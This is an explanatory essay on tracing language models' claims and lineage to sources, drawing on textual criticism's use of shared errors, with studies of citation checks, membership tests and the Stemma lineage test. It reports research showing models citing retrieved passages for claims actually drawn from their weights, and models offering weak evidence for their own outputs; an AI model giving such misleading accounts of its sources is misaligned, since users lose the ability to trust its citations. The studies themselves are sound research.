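# Tracing a language model's claims to their sources with the methods of textual criticism

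## What it means to trace a model's claim to a source

Tracing a language model's claim to a source means finding out where the claim came from and through what steps it reached the model's output. The origin and the steps together are the claim's provenance. A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Its developers train it on a very large body of text, the training corpus, and most of what it can state about the world comes in some way from that corpus. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) lists copyright audits, misinformation forensics, safety debugging and dataset curation as tasks that require tracing provenance.

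Editors of ancient texts have faced a similar problem for centuries. They usually have only late copies of a lost original, and they use the mistakes that copies share to work out which of them descend from a common source. Their discipline is called textual criticism. Historians work out which accounts depend on which, and plagiarism detectors look for borrowed text. How much these methods help with a language model depends on what one means by "where did this come from?", which can be any of several questions.

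### How a claim gets into a model's output

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example of training because its makers released the data, code and intermediate versions for every stage (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The first stage, pretraining, covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web text, academic PDFs and other material. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares those probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make that token slightly more probable. The model then trained on another 100 billion tokens, with more mathematics, code and question-answering, and after that on long documents.

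After that, the developers trained the model on sample answers to imitate, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally on problems for which the program rewarded answers that were verified as correct. A claim can enter the model at any of these stages.

Training does not store a fact together with its source. Each web page shifts the weights slightly, and billions of other pages shift the same weights. As Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracing the Data Trail*, a model's parameters do not link back to the training data by default. The model also has little room for a copy of the corpus. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate the smaller Olmo 3 model, with 7 billion parameters, could hold roughly 3 gigabytes. *Operationalising the Superficial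 Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the model's pretraining text at 23.7 terabytes, more than seven thousand times as much. The comparison is rough, because Morris and colleagues measured models of at most 1.5 billion parameters and text compresses well, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large.

Developers who plan ahead can train a model to report its sources. In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each of five datasets its own tag and trained two models to tag their answers on request. They added the right tag about 96% of the time, averaged over the datasets. The tag identifies only the dataset, not the page within it.

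Many systems also fetch documents while they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A search component finds passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input, and the model cites them in its answer. The passages don't change the model's weights, and a reader might expect the citations to establish where the claims in these answers came from.

A model's citation doesn't always show where its claim came from. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) took answers whose key value, such as a date, also appeared in the retrieved passages, replaced that value throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. If the model now gave the false value, it had drawn on the passages, and if it repeated the original, it had drawn on its weights. Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from the weights, and the four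 larger models cited a passage for nearly all of these claims too. The rate depends on how far the date is moved. For one 7-billion-parameter model, it was 4.6% when the false date was a few years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. The method can distinguish the two sources only when they disagree, so it doesn't show which one a model uses in the ordinary case, where they agree.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested the same weakness by altering a document. One of their models correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. They pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked the question again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's plot summary, although the Ledger article was still available. Such insertions moved between 9% and 15% of the baseline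 model's citations on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and about 3% on a fourth set drawn from the web. A citation therefore points to a document that resembles the answer, which need not be the one the answer came from.

### Five questions in one

Suppose a stone bridge in a small town opened in 1847, and in 2009 a local blogger typed the year as 1874. A travel site copied the date from the blog, the town's tourist page copied it from the travel site, and a quiz site copied it from the tourist page. Then the blog went offline. A developer trains model A on a web crawl that includes the three copies and the county archive's page, which has the correct date, but not the blog. After training ends, a newspaper also prints 1874. Another company then trains model B partly on model A's answers, and none of these pages are in its corpus. Both models now give 1874 as the opening date.

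One way to trace a claim is to find the documents that state it, which here are the travel site, the tourist page, the quiz site and the newspaper. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls this corroborative attribution and points out that any other model with the same output would get the same list. The newspaper belongs on the list even though it was published too late for model A to have learned from it.

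Which documents changed the output is a question about cause. Worledge and colleagues define it by comparing the model's original answer with the one it gives after being retrained without a document. Suppose a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres. If the retrained model answers "at least 3,000 kilometers", the missing document contributed to the claim. If it answers 3,475,000 metres, the document did not, because the claim is the same in other units. (Researchers more often measure the change in the probability of the original answer, which can be large even when the meaning stays the same.) The size of such a change is the document's influence. In the case of the bridge, there may be no single document responsible. With three copies in the corpus, model A might well say 1874 after the loss of any one of them. A page that never mentions the bridge, perhaps a history of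 the railway that gave the valley a dozen other bridges in 1874, could also have made the difference.

*Was a given text in the training data?* The tourist page and the archive's page were, but the blog and the newspaper were not. The model gave the wrong date even though the archive's page had the correct one, so a text's presence in the training data can imply little about the model's output. It is also hard for an outsider to determine whether a text was included. Morris and colleagues extrapolate from their experiments that most modern models train on too much data for a reliable test of whether the average text was among it.

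*Which other model did the behaviour come from?* Model B got the date from model A, so an auditor who searched B's corpus for the web pages would find none of them. Hohensinner and colleagues warn that proprietary or biased material can pass from a teacher model to its student in this way, adding a second layer of unknown sources. Model lineage is the descent of one model from another, whether through its outputs, further training or the merging of weights. Because a model may have several parents, *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that returns a set of candidate models, built to include all the true ancestors at a chosen level of confidence.

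The blogger first made the claim, on a page that was in neither model's corpus. Sometimes the inventor is on record. *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, reports that researchers at Gothenburg University made up an eye disease, "bixonimania", and put fake papers about it online, and that ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot went on to present it as real. Knowing who invented the disease doesn't settle whether a given chatbot's claim came from its training or from papers it fetched while answering.

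More often, copies obscure the original source. Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) built 100 such cases for *LaunderBench*. In one, several pages date a fictional town to 1204, but all of them depend on one anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing. They gave twelve models the pages, including the original post. Seven models presented such claims as established fact in 29% to 96% of the cases, and the other five did so in at most 5%. But two of those five, Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet, were cautious because of how the original post was worded. When every page had the same neutral tone, with no admission of guessing (the blogger in the bridge story makes none either), and only the citation links differed, these two models accepted most of the single-source claims.

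Which of the five matters depends on who is asking. A publisher with a copyright complaint cares about membership and very little about the blogger. The town wants the list of pages so that it can get them corrected. Model A's developer needs to know about influence in order to remove the wrong date.

### Tracing a wording and tracing a claim

Suppose model A writes "The bridge opened to traffic in 1874." The phrase "opened to traffic in" appears on many pages about other bridges, while a tourist page about this bridge has only "built 1874" under a photograph. Searching for the wording therefore returns pages about the wrong bridges. Searching for the claim finds pages about the right bridge but can't distinguish one copy from another, since they all make the same claim. To tell them apart, the model has to reproduce a peculiarity of wording found on only one site, such as a misspelling of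 the architect's name.

Worledge and colleagues give three tests for whether a document supports an output. An exact match requires the same words, while a valid paraphrase or an entailment (the output follows logically from the document) requires only the same claim.

Li and colleagues tested how well search methods find the documents that support a model's answer, rather than documents that only resemble them. They trained nine models on 3,537 invented encyclopaedia articles, together with paraphrases of them and "anti-documents", which keep an article's topic, names and much of its wording but delete or alter the facts that answer the test questions. Each method ranked the candidate documents for a given answer. The best of eleven standard methods placed a true source among its top ten for 37.3% of the answers, averaged over plain and disguised questions. A ranking model trained with anti-documents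 as counterexamples reached 52.2%. Any paraphrase of the right article counted as a hit, so the scores measure how often a method found a document that makes the claim, but they don't identify which copy the model learned it from.

### What an auditor can get at

An auditor's options depend on what the developer hands over.

| The auditor has | Questions this opens |
| --- | --- |
| Text output only | Which public documents state the claim; signs of lineage in the outputs of two models |
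| Output probabilities | Membership tests on a text already in hand; whether an answer relied on a retrieved passage |
| Weights | Estimates of influence for candidate documents; lineage, by comparing the parameters of two models |
| Full corpus | Membership, by looking the text up; every training document that states the claim; influence, if the auditor can also retrain the model or has its weights |

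No row addresses who first made the claim. The blog is missing from the corpus, so anyone trying to find it has to search outside the model, in web archives and page histories.

Auditors have black-box access when they can only send queries and observe the results, and white-box access when they have the weights. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, place access to output probabilities between the two and call it grey-box access. They regard black-box access as the minimum for any audit, partly because the evidence it yields indisputably comes from the system being audited. These three levels do not cover training data. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) calls access to training data, documentation, code and internal test results "outside-the-box". According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), third parties often get little more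 than black-box access.

Probabilities provide evidence about a claim's source that the text alone does not. When Abbas and colleagues tried to spot claims that came from the model's weights, the usual citation check, whether the passage supports the claim, did no better than chance. Comparing the probability of the disputed word with and without the retrieved passages did better, averaging 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. They still judge this too inaccurate to act on.

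Even with full access, exact tracing is expensive. Ettinger and colleagues put the computing for the larger Olmo 3 model, from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished reasoning version, at 56 days on 1,024 processors, or about $2.75 million. To learn exactly how one pretraining document affected one answer, an auditor would have to repeat most of that computing without the document, and do the same for every other document they wanted to test.

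*Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides the available methods into those that infer a source after the output exists and those that plant evidence beforehand. Researchers hold four competing views about these methods. Some think comparing texts can reveal much about a claim's source, whether by matching wording, as the search tool OLMoTrace does for Olmo models, or by looking for errors that two texts are unlikely to have made separately. Others argue that a text is a source only if it had a causal effect on the output, and that influence functions can estimate this effect without retraining the model. A third group uses membership tests to answer a narrower question, whether a particular text was in the training corpus at all. A fourth holds that inferring sources from the output will remain too unreliable, so developers should record or mark their sources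 before training begins.

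## How editors infer lost sources from shared errors

Textual critics can infer lost sources from shared mistakes because, before printing, scribes copied books by hand from earlier copies, repeating their mistakes and adding a few more. Most of those copies no longer exist. *On the Transmission of Texts* (Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau, 2025) estimates that about 99% of the manuscripts of Old French tales of chivalry have disappeared, along with up to 60% of the tales.

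The surviving copies of a text are called witnesses, and a reading is what one witness has at a place where the witnesses differ. Editors usually work back from the witnesses to the author's words by the genealogical method, also known as Lachmann's method after the German classicist Karl Lachmann (1793–1851). According to the *Handbook of Stemmatology* (Roelli, 2020), Lachmann became famous for an edition of Lucretius in which he reconstructed the supposed earliest manuscript, but he contributed little to the method's central idea of classifying witnesses by their errors. The French medievalist Gaston Paris first applied that idea systematically in 1872. Paul Maas, another German classicist, set out the whole procedure in 1927 as something close to an algorithm.

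### The method step by step

In the handbook, Paolo Chiesa works through the case of Seneca's *Apocolocyntosis*, a satire on the emperor Claudius. The case is small enough to follow from start to finish. The editor first collects the witnesses. The three that matter most here are S in St Gallen, V in Valenciennes and L in London, which date from the ninth to the twelfth century. The editor then aligns the three texts and lists every place where they differ.

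At each of those places, the editor must decide which reading is original and which is an error. An error here is any departure from the original, including a deliberate change. Sense, grammar and metre often settle it. In one line Claudius is about to throw dice from a rattling box (*missurus erat resonante*), where S has *missurus fratrae sonante*, which is nonsense. Elsewhere the emperor Augustus asks what he can say about so many murdered men, and such distinguished ones (*tot ac talibus viris*). S is correct here, but V and L both have the meaningless *actibus* in place of *ac talibus*.

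Editors next group the witnesses by the errors they share. Two scribes are unlikely to have written *actibus* independently, so V and L probably descend from a lost copy that already had it. V and L also agree on the correct *erat resonante*, but that isn't evidence that they are related, because scribes who copy accurately will agree whether or not they worked from the same book.

All three witnesses also share a mistake. Seneca mentioned the *Faba* mime, a low kind of stage show, but they have *famam* or *fama* ("fame") instead of *Fabam*. Chiesa infers that all three descend from a single lost copy, which editors call the archetype, that already contained errors. This mistake alone is weaker evidence than *actibus*, since any medieval scribe puzzled by *Fabam* might have replaced it with the common word. But every manuscript also appears to lack the same large piece of text between chapters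 7 and 8, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

The editor also discards any witness that is only a copy of another surviving one, because it adds no evidence about the original. Under Maas's test, if B is a copy of A, then B should have all of A's significant errors and at least one more of its own. Neither S nor V can be the source of the others, because each has errors of its own that later witnesses lack, and L is too late to be the source of either.

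Occasionally, physical evidence proves that one manuscript was copied from another. Roelli's handbook mentions a speck of straw that was stuck to a page of a Euripides manuscript until 1960. The scribe of another manuscript had taken it for punctuation and copied it.

The editor can now draw the stemma, the family tree of the copies. The archetype has two descendants, S and the lost parent of V and L. If S and V agree against L, the change happened in L and the editor can ignore it. If V and L agree against S, they count as only one witness because they share a lost parent. The stemma then gives both readings equal weight, and the editor has to choose between them on other grounds. Where the archetype itself was wrong, as with *famam*, the editor can only guess at the original, and nobody can guess the text missing after chapter 7.

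### How much a shared error is worth

V and L also share the mistake *nimium* ("too much") for *mimum* ("mime"). Chiesa gives it no weight by itself, because both scribes could easily have replaced an unfamiliar word with a very common one. Maas called an error that does count as evidence an "indicative error". It must be unlikely to happen twice and hard for a later scribe to notice and correct. If a scribe could easily correct it, a witness without the error might still belong to the family.

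A likelihood ratio puts a number on the difference between *actibus* and *nimium*. It compares how probable the agreement is under two explanations:

likelihood ratio = chance of the agreement given a common source ÷ chance of the agreement without one

"Common source" here means a lost copy later than the original, since every witness goes back to the original. Suppose a scribe copying the correct text has a chance *p* of making one particular error. Without a common source, two scribes share the error only if both make it, which has a chance of *p* × *p*. With a common source, the scribe of the lost copy can make the error once, with chance *p*, and the other two only have to repeat it. (If the lost copy was correct, both might still make the error, which adds (1 − *p*) × *p* × *p*.) The values of *p* below are invented for illustration.

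| What V and L have in common | *p* | Chance with a common source | Chance without one | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A trivial error | 1 in 5 | 0.232 | 0.04 | 5.8 |
| A distinctive error | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001001 | 0.000001 | about 1,000 |
| The correct reading, where the distinctive error was possible | 1 in 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.999 |

For a rare error the ratio is roughly 1/*p*, so a shared error is stronger evidence of kinship the less likely a scribe is to make it. *Stemma* (2026), a test of whether language models are related, relies on the same principle. Agreement in correct readings does not prove kinship, because it is almost equally probable whether or not the manuscripts are related (last row).

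The editor multiplies the starting odds of a common source by the ratio. If those odds were 1 to 100, the trivial error raises them only to about 1 to 17, while the distinctive error raises them to 10 to 1.

A 2019 thesis by the philologist Marchetti, which Paolo Trovato describes in Roelli's handbook, compared five copies of Dante's *Commedia* with the manuscripts their scribes had worked from. These professional scribes introduced a new significant error only about once in 800 lines. The chance of one particular significant error in a given line would on average be lower still, so 1 in 1,000 is plausible for a distinctive mistake. But many more scribes will miscopy a hard word like *Fabam* than an easy one.

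Ratios for several errors can be multiplied together if the errors are independent. Four trivial errors at 5.8 each come to about 1,130, slightly more than the single distinctive one. The philologist Alberto Vàrvaro made the same point without numbers in 1970, observing that the longer a series of weak agreements is, the less likely it is to be chance. But the product depends heavily on the estimate of *p*. If the true *p* for each trivial error is 1 in 2, not 1 in 5, the combined ratio is only 39. Scribes trained in the same school may also share a spelling habit that repeatedly produces the same slip, in which case the tenth agreement adds very little evidence to the first nine.

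### Independent recurrence and mixed descent

Philologists call the independent recurrence of the same error polygenesis. The letters of Sidonius, a late Roman writer, show the trouble it can cause. In a nineteenth-century edition, Friedrich Leo grouped the manuscript M with the manuscript T. Jurczak (2026), in *Testing stemmata against the evidence*, analysed the variants printed in that edition by computer and found that M agrees with a different group at 308 places. Most of these agreements are in spelling, which scribes often change independently. Leo had relied on gaps that M and T share and on the order in which they give the letters. Such features are rare, but each is much stronger evidence than a spelling, and a count of variant readings leaves them out.

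A scribe could also use two manuscripts, copying from one and correcting from the other. Philologists call this mixed descent "contamination", and the resulting copy shares some errors with each source. If the scribe takes the better reading every time, his copy may have no visible errors, and an editor could mistake it for an excellent independent witness. Maas thought contamination had no remedy. Mixing is common in long, popular works. Trovato reports that a change of source manuscript partway through affects more than 15% of the transmission of the *Commedia*.

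Jacques Froger suggested in 1968 that an editor could at least identify the main source by counting agreements. If a witness agrees with one group 15 times and with an incompatible group once, he put the probability in favour of the first group at 15/16, or 94%. This method treats all agreements as equal, though one reading such as *actibus* could be stronger evidence than fifteen shared spellings. It also discards the minority agreement, which is the evidence a second source would leave.

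Sometimes the mixture is clear from counts of shared readings. The historian Theodor Mommsen sorted the manuscripts of Jordanes' *Getica*, a sixth-century history of the Goths, into three groups and placed a Milan manuscript, A, in the first. Jurczak counted the substantive departures from Mommsen's text that A shares with other witnesses. It shares 22 with the first group alone, 22 with the second alone, 34 with the third alone, and 37 with the second and third together. No single position on a tree accounts for all of these. A later editor, working with a manuscript Mommsen didn't know, moved A to its own branch and treated it as contaminated.

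### The missing root and the two-way split

Suppose witnesses A and B have one word where C and D have another, and both words make good sense. One pair has inherited a change, but the editor can't tell which from the agreement alone. The editor can still group A with B and C with D, but the resulting tree is unrooted, meaning that it doesn't show where the original belongs or the direction of copying. To root it, the editor has to judge which readings are errors, which requires knowledge of the author and the language.

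The *Lai de l'Ombre*, a short thirteenth-century French poem in seven manuscripts, shows how much rests on that judgement. Joseph Bédier, who edited it twice, first divided the manuscripts into two families. Henri Quentin, a Benedictine monk who grouped manuscripts by all their variants and decided the direction only afterwards, divided them into three. Jurczak found that the two schemes are largely the same unrooted tree with the root in different places. (Quentin also gave one manuscript a second source, which no tree can show.)

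A third position for the root, next to manuscripts A and B, does best when departures are measured against Bédier's printed text. It gives 276 shared departures, compared with 258 and 255 for the other two positions. But Bédier had printed the text of A, so wherever A and B differed from the other manuscripts, the others counted as departing from the original. When Jurczak used the majority reading as the standard, all three positions tied.

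Bédier also made the most famous objection to the genealogical method. In 1928 he reported that 105 of 110 stemmata he had collected from editions of French texts divided into exactly two branches at the top. An editor with three branches can mechanically recover the original reading from the agreement of two, but an editor with only two branches has to choose when they disagree. The method was supposed to reduce that freedom, and Bédier suspected that editors were unconsciously arranging their stemmata to keep it. He preferred to print one good manuscript and correct only its obvious errors.

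The loss of manuscripts explains much of the pattern. A tree that starts with three branches often ends up with two because whole branches die out. Camps and colleagues simulated this with a model in which each manuscript could, by chance, be copied or destroyed at every step. A program then drew the stemma that an ideal philologist would infer from the survivors. Without any editorial bias, between 60% and 64% of the simulated trees split in two at the top, compared with 77% of 117 real stemmata. Camps and colleagues regard Bédier's puzzle as solved, but acknowledge that the simulated share is still a little low.

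Jurczak counted the explicit top divisions in two series of the *Monumenta Germaniae Historica*, a large collection of sources for medieval history, and found that 90 of 94 were two-way. Three editors drew 70 of them, so the result may reflect those editors more than the method.

Scribes making the same error independently could account for part of the excess. If three scribes copy the archetype separately and two happen to make the same slip, their copies look like a family, and the three-way split appears to be a two-way one. In a long enough text, such a slip is almost certain to occur somewhere, so a method that treats any agreement as proof of kinship will keep finding families that never existed. Jurczak proposes accepting a family only if it has more support than coincidence would produce, and estimating that level from the manuscripts themselves.

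### Finding the best-supported tree by computer

Scholars have used computers to build stemmata for decades, often with programs borrowed from evolutionary biology, where the problem of descent with modification is much the same. Jurczak turns the editor's reasoning into a search problem. The witnesses that share a reading form a candidate family, whose weight is the number of places where exactly those witnesses share a reading. Two families cross if some witnesses belong to both, some only to the first, some only to the second and some to neither. For example, BC would cross AB because B is in both, A is only in AB, C is only in BC and D is in neither.

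A tree can't contain two families that cross. Conversely, Peter Buneman showed in 1971 that any set of families without a crossing fits exactly one unrooted tree. The best-supported stemma is therefore the tree that fits the non-crossing set with the greatest total weight. To find it, the program sets *y* to 1 for each family it keeps and 0 for each it drops, and maximises the sum of weight × *y* over all families, with *y*₁ + *y*₂ ≤ 1 for every pair that crosses.

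Jurczak illustrates this with six witnesses, A to F, that differ at ten places. The heaviest set of compatible groups is AB, ABC and DE, with a total weight of 8. A and B are the closest pair, C joins them, D and E form another pair, and F is on its own. Once the editor decides which readings are original, the tree has three branches descending from the archetype: ABC, DE and F.

The program guarantees that no compatible set is heavier than the one it finds, but that set may not be the true history, because the program counts every place equally, whether the variant is a spelling difference or a reading like *actibus*. Jurczak ran the exact search alongside older methods on Heinrichi, a Finnish text that volunteers copied by hand under controlled conditions, with 37 witnesses and 1,208 places of variation. The organisers recorded who copied from whom, which allows a direct test. Jurczak ran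 the same comparison on a real text, the passion of Donatus of Arezzo, where the only standard is the modern editor's stemma, with its 12 named families.

| Method | Heinrichi: score against the true tree (%) | Donatus: editor's families recovered (of 12) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neighbour joining (builds the tree from overall distances) | 67.9 | 8 |
| Roelli and Bachmann's weighting of likely indicative errors | 68.6 | 9 |
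| Maximum parsimony (fewest changes) | 81.7 | 9 |
| Bayesian inference | 82.2 | 8 |
| Semstem (designed for manuscripts) | 81.1–83.9 | 5–6 |
| Jurczak's exact search | 79.1–82.3 | 8–10 |

The exact search is about as accurate as the best older methods. Its score is a range because several trees tie for first place. The Bayesian score is only a rough guide because that run never converged. The low score for the weighting of indicative errors is a little awkward for the theory. Giving more weight to distinctive errors is sound in principle, but a program first has to recognise them, and this one evidently didn't recognise them well enough on Heinrichi.

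### Where an editor's tree lacks evidence

The search is more useful for checking a stemma that already exists. Jurczak's "evidence map" gives three figures for each family in an editor's tree. Support is the number of places where all the family's members share a reading that no other witness has. Crossing weight is the combined support of the rival families that cross this one. Stability is how often the family reappears when the program draws places at random from the data, with repeats, and solves the problem again.

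In 2018, Pierluigi Licciardello edited the passion of Donatus from 54 manuscripts. Six of his twelve families are well supported on this test. One pair of manuscripts shares 188 readings found nowhere else. But the 29-member family at the top of his stemma has no supporting readings. The crossing weight against it is 805, and it appeared in fewer than 10% of the 200 resampled trees.

That doesn't prove Licciardello wrong. A family loses a supporting reading whenever a single member departs from it, which will happen often with 29 members. He may also have inferred the family from many partial agreements, or from something other than readings. But the data were biased toward his tree. His printed notes often cite a whole family by one letter, and Jurczak's transcription expanded each letter into all the members, so part of the tree was already in the input. Without that expansion, no method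 recovered more than two of the twelve families. The top family has no support even with this bias, which is a reason to ask what evidence he based it on.

Donatus isn't an isolated case. Jurczak applied a similar test, with thresholds fixed in advance, to fourteen texts from the *Monumenta* and found that the editors' own printed variants supported the top division in four, contradicted it in four and left it undecided in six. The evidence was much better lower down, where most of the smaller groups on which editors had based their texts showed up clearly in five further editions.

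### Language models as stemma builders

Jurczak also gave the Heinrichi and Donatus data to fifteen language models, with anonymous labels in place of the manuscripts' names, and asked each for a tree. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 83.3 on Heinrichi over three runs, slightly above the exact search, but three more runs brought its average down to 82.5. The next best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 72.0. On Donatus, Claude Fable 5.2 recovered 8 or 9 of the 12 families. The true history of Heinrichi has been public since 2007, so a model might have recognised the text from its readings. Jurczak ran no disguised version to rule this out.

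The evidence the models gave for their trees was much worse than the best of the trees. Eight models made a total of 306 claims about readings that a program could check against the data. In 63% of the claims, every witness named had the feature in question, and in another 30% only some did. Only 125 claims (41%) met the method's definition of support, which also requires that no witness outside the family has the same feature. Many of the rest were true but useless as evidence, such as the claim that V and L agree on a word that S also has.

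Fable built the best trees, but only 5 of its 34 claims met the definition. Of Grok 4.7's 31 claims, 28 met it, but its trees averaged 57.7 on Heinrichi, well below even neighbour joining. An editor who wanted to print Fable's tree would have to redo the search for evidence for its branches.

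## Using shared errors to trace phrases and models to a common source

Some language models will complete a sentence about laboratory methods with "vegetative electron microscopy", a technique that does not exist. The phrase is as strange as the *actibus* that V and L share. Researchers have traced it much as an editor would, by working out how the mistake could have arisen and then checking which witnesses have it.

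### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

Retraction Watch, a news site that covers flawed and fraudulent research, reports that a Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a journal article in 2022. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fake papers, searched for the phrase and found it in several more articles, most of them by authors from Iran. Investigators like him treat an odd phrase as a sign that a text came from a paper mill, a business that produces fake articles. The article the chemist noticed also matched an advertisement for authorship posted in Farsi on Telegram, which was separate evidence that it came from a paper mill.

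Magazinov suggested that the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" came from a two-column article from 1959, which has "vegetative" in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. Software that reads straight across the page would join them. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, blame the faulty digitisation of two 1950s papers in *Bacteriological Reviews*. They also give a second origin in Farsi, where the words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. Two papers from Iran, published in 2017 and 2019, use the phrase in English captions and abstracts, presumably in place of "scanning electron microscopy".

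This error apparently arose twice, though it looks almost impossible to make more than once. Someone composing in English would almost never produce the phrase, but someone translating from Farsi can produce it with a one-dot error whenever they name a very common instrument. By April 2025 the phrase was in 22 papers, and several of them could have acquired it separately. The likelihood ratio for this shared error is therefore much lower between two translated papers than between two texts written in English.

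To find out whether language models had picked up the phrase, Snoswell and colleagues gave them passages from the original papers to continue. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consistently supplied it, as did the later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The earlier GPT-2 and BERT did not. For one passage, the 17 most probable continuations from a version of GPT-3.5 all contained the phrase, and they were 2.2 times as probable as the next alternative.

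The phrase's source is inferred rather than observed. Snoswell and colleagues compared what was known about the models' training data and concluded that the phrase most likely came from Common Crawl, a free archive of scraped web pages. In Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real*, Witzenberger dates its arrival in the same way, because models older than GPT-3 don't produce it. The inference is reasonable, since OpenAI trained GPT-3 largely on Common Crawl and had not used it for GPT-2. But GPT-3 is also more than a hundred times larger, and larger models retain more rare phrases, so the phrase could have been in GPT-2's training data without the model retaining it.

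The tests also don't show which page GPT-3 learned the phrase from, and Snoswell and colleagues don't identify one in the crawl, which is millions of gigabytes in size. The source could have been a badly digitised paper from the 1950s or one of the Iranian abstracts, since both were available before GPT-3. To decide between them, an editor would look for a second shared error. When software reads across two columns, it garbles every line, so a model that had learned from such a page might also reproduce some of the nonsense around the phrase. An abstract with one mistranslated word would not contain that surrounding nonsense.

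More generally, a model's ability to complete a text doesn't prove that the whole text was in its training data. In an experiment reported in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), the experimenters fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a small set of examples) on text that contained only scattered fragments of a passage, surrounded by gibberish. The model then completed much of the passage almost word for word. The experimenters designed the examples to produce this result, and nobody is likely to have done the same for electron microscopy.

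### The Stemma test

A single phrase is weak evidence for a family. A stronger test would use many errors and estimate how often unrelated models make each one. Zhang, Safronov and Martin do this in *Stemma*, though they trace models rather than phrases. Their test estimates whether a suspect model belongs to the same lineage as a source model. It requires the source's output probabilities but only text from the suspect.

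Multiple-choice questions take the place of the passages where manuscripts differ. Each model is a witness, and the option it chooses is its reading. The auditor draws 3,000 questions at random from MMLU, a large collection of four-option exam questions, and puts each one to the source model four times, rotating the options so that each appears once in every position. This exposes any model that favours "C" regardless of content, because it will choose a different option each time.

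A question is eligible for the test if it meets four conditions:

- Stable: the source chooses the same option in at least three of the four rotations.
- Wrong: that option is not the correct answer.
- Robust: on average over the rotations, the source gives that option at least as high a probability as its strongest competitor. The larger the margin, the less likely further training is to change the answer.
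- Rare: an unrelated model, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, chooses the same wrong option in at most one rotation.

The program ranks the eligible questions, favouring a large margin and a low rate of agreement with Phi, and keeps the best 40. The suspect then answers these in all four rotations, which gives 160 answers:

alignment score = answers that repeat the source's wrong choice ÷ 160

An answer that the program can't interpret counts as a mismatch.

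Zhang and colleagues illustrate the effect of the selection with Qwen-2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On 40 random questions, a version that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions gave the same answer as Qwen-2.5-7B on 32, while an unrelated Alibaba model, Qwen3-1.7B, did so on 21. On 40 selected questions, the related model gave the same answer on 39 and the unrelated one on 10, which is the number expected from guessing at random among four options.

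For the main experiment they collected 56 public models in seven families and used 14 of them as sources. Testing each source against every other model gave 770 pairs, of which 98 were related. The area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random related pair scores higher than a random unrelated one, was 0.967. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test detected 87.8% of the related pairs. In whole numbers, it found 86 of the 98 while wrongly flagging at most 6 of the 672 unrelated pairs. (How much a positive result is worth in practice also depends on how many suspects are related to begin with.)

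The test also remained accurate when Zhang and colleagues deployed the suspect models in different ways. They told models to think step by step, added retrieved passages to the question, varied the randomness of the output and, in one case, instructed the model to impersonate Stephen Hawking. The AUC was 0.995 over 1,260 pairs that included these variants.

### Do the errors carry the evidence?

An editor gives no weight to agreement in correct readings. The Stemma test can be used to check this rule, because Zhang and colleagues ran it on 40 questions each time with less and less selection.

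| Questions used | AUC | Related pairs detected at a 1% false-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.751 | 14.3% |
| Random, from those the source answers wrongly | 0.844 | 43.9% |
| Random, from those that meet all four conditions | 0.948 | 67.4% |
| The 40 highest-ranked | 0.967 | 87.8% |

Dropping the questions that the source answered correctly tripled the detection rate. This supports the editor's rule, but a wrong answer alone is not enough, because many models choose the same attractive wrong option, much as scribes replaced *mimum* with *nimium*. More than half of the total improvement came from choosing better errors, meaning wrong answers that are rare, stable and robust. These conditions match Maas's definition of an indicative error quite closely, because a rare answer is unlikely to arise twice and a stable, robust one is unlikely to disappear in later copying.

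The comparison can't show which of these qualities matters most, because it introduced the conditions on stability, robustness and rarity together. It also leaves out rare correct answers. Errors are useful because they are often rarer than correct answers, so if the source correctly answered a very hard question that almost every other model got wrong, a suspect's agreement should be good evidence too.

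A rival method, Model Provenance Testing, does well without selecting errors. It gives the source and the suspect 5,000 sentence openings and counts how often they continue with the same token. When Zhang and colleagues gave every model plain text, its AUC was 0.988, above the Stemma test's 0.965. Its AUC was only 0.556, barely better than guessing, in the main experiment, where many suspects received their questions in a chat format, which adds text around the question, while half of the sources received plain text.

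At a 1% false-positive rate, the Stemma test still detected more, 89.8% against the rival's 81.6%. But for the instruction-trained sources alone, the rival detected 93.9% and the Stemma test 87.8%. The rival probably did worse in the combined figures because its scores run higher for some kinds of source than for others, so one threshold doesn't suit them all. The rival's success fits Vàrvaro's point about a long series of weak agreements, since 5,000 ordinary continuations can provide as much evidence as 160 answers to carefully chosen questions. The main advantage of using errors appears to be that they survive a change of format.

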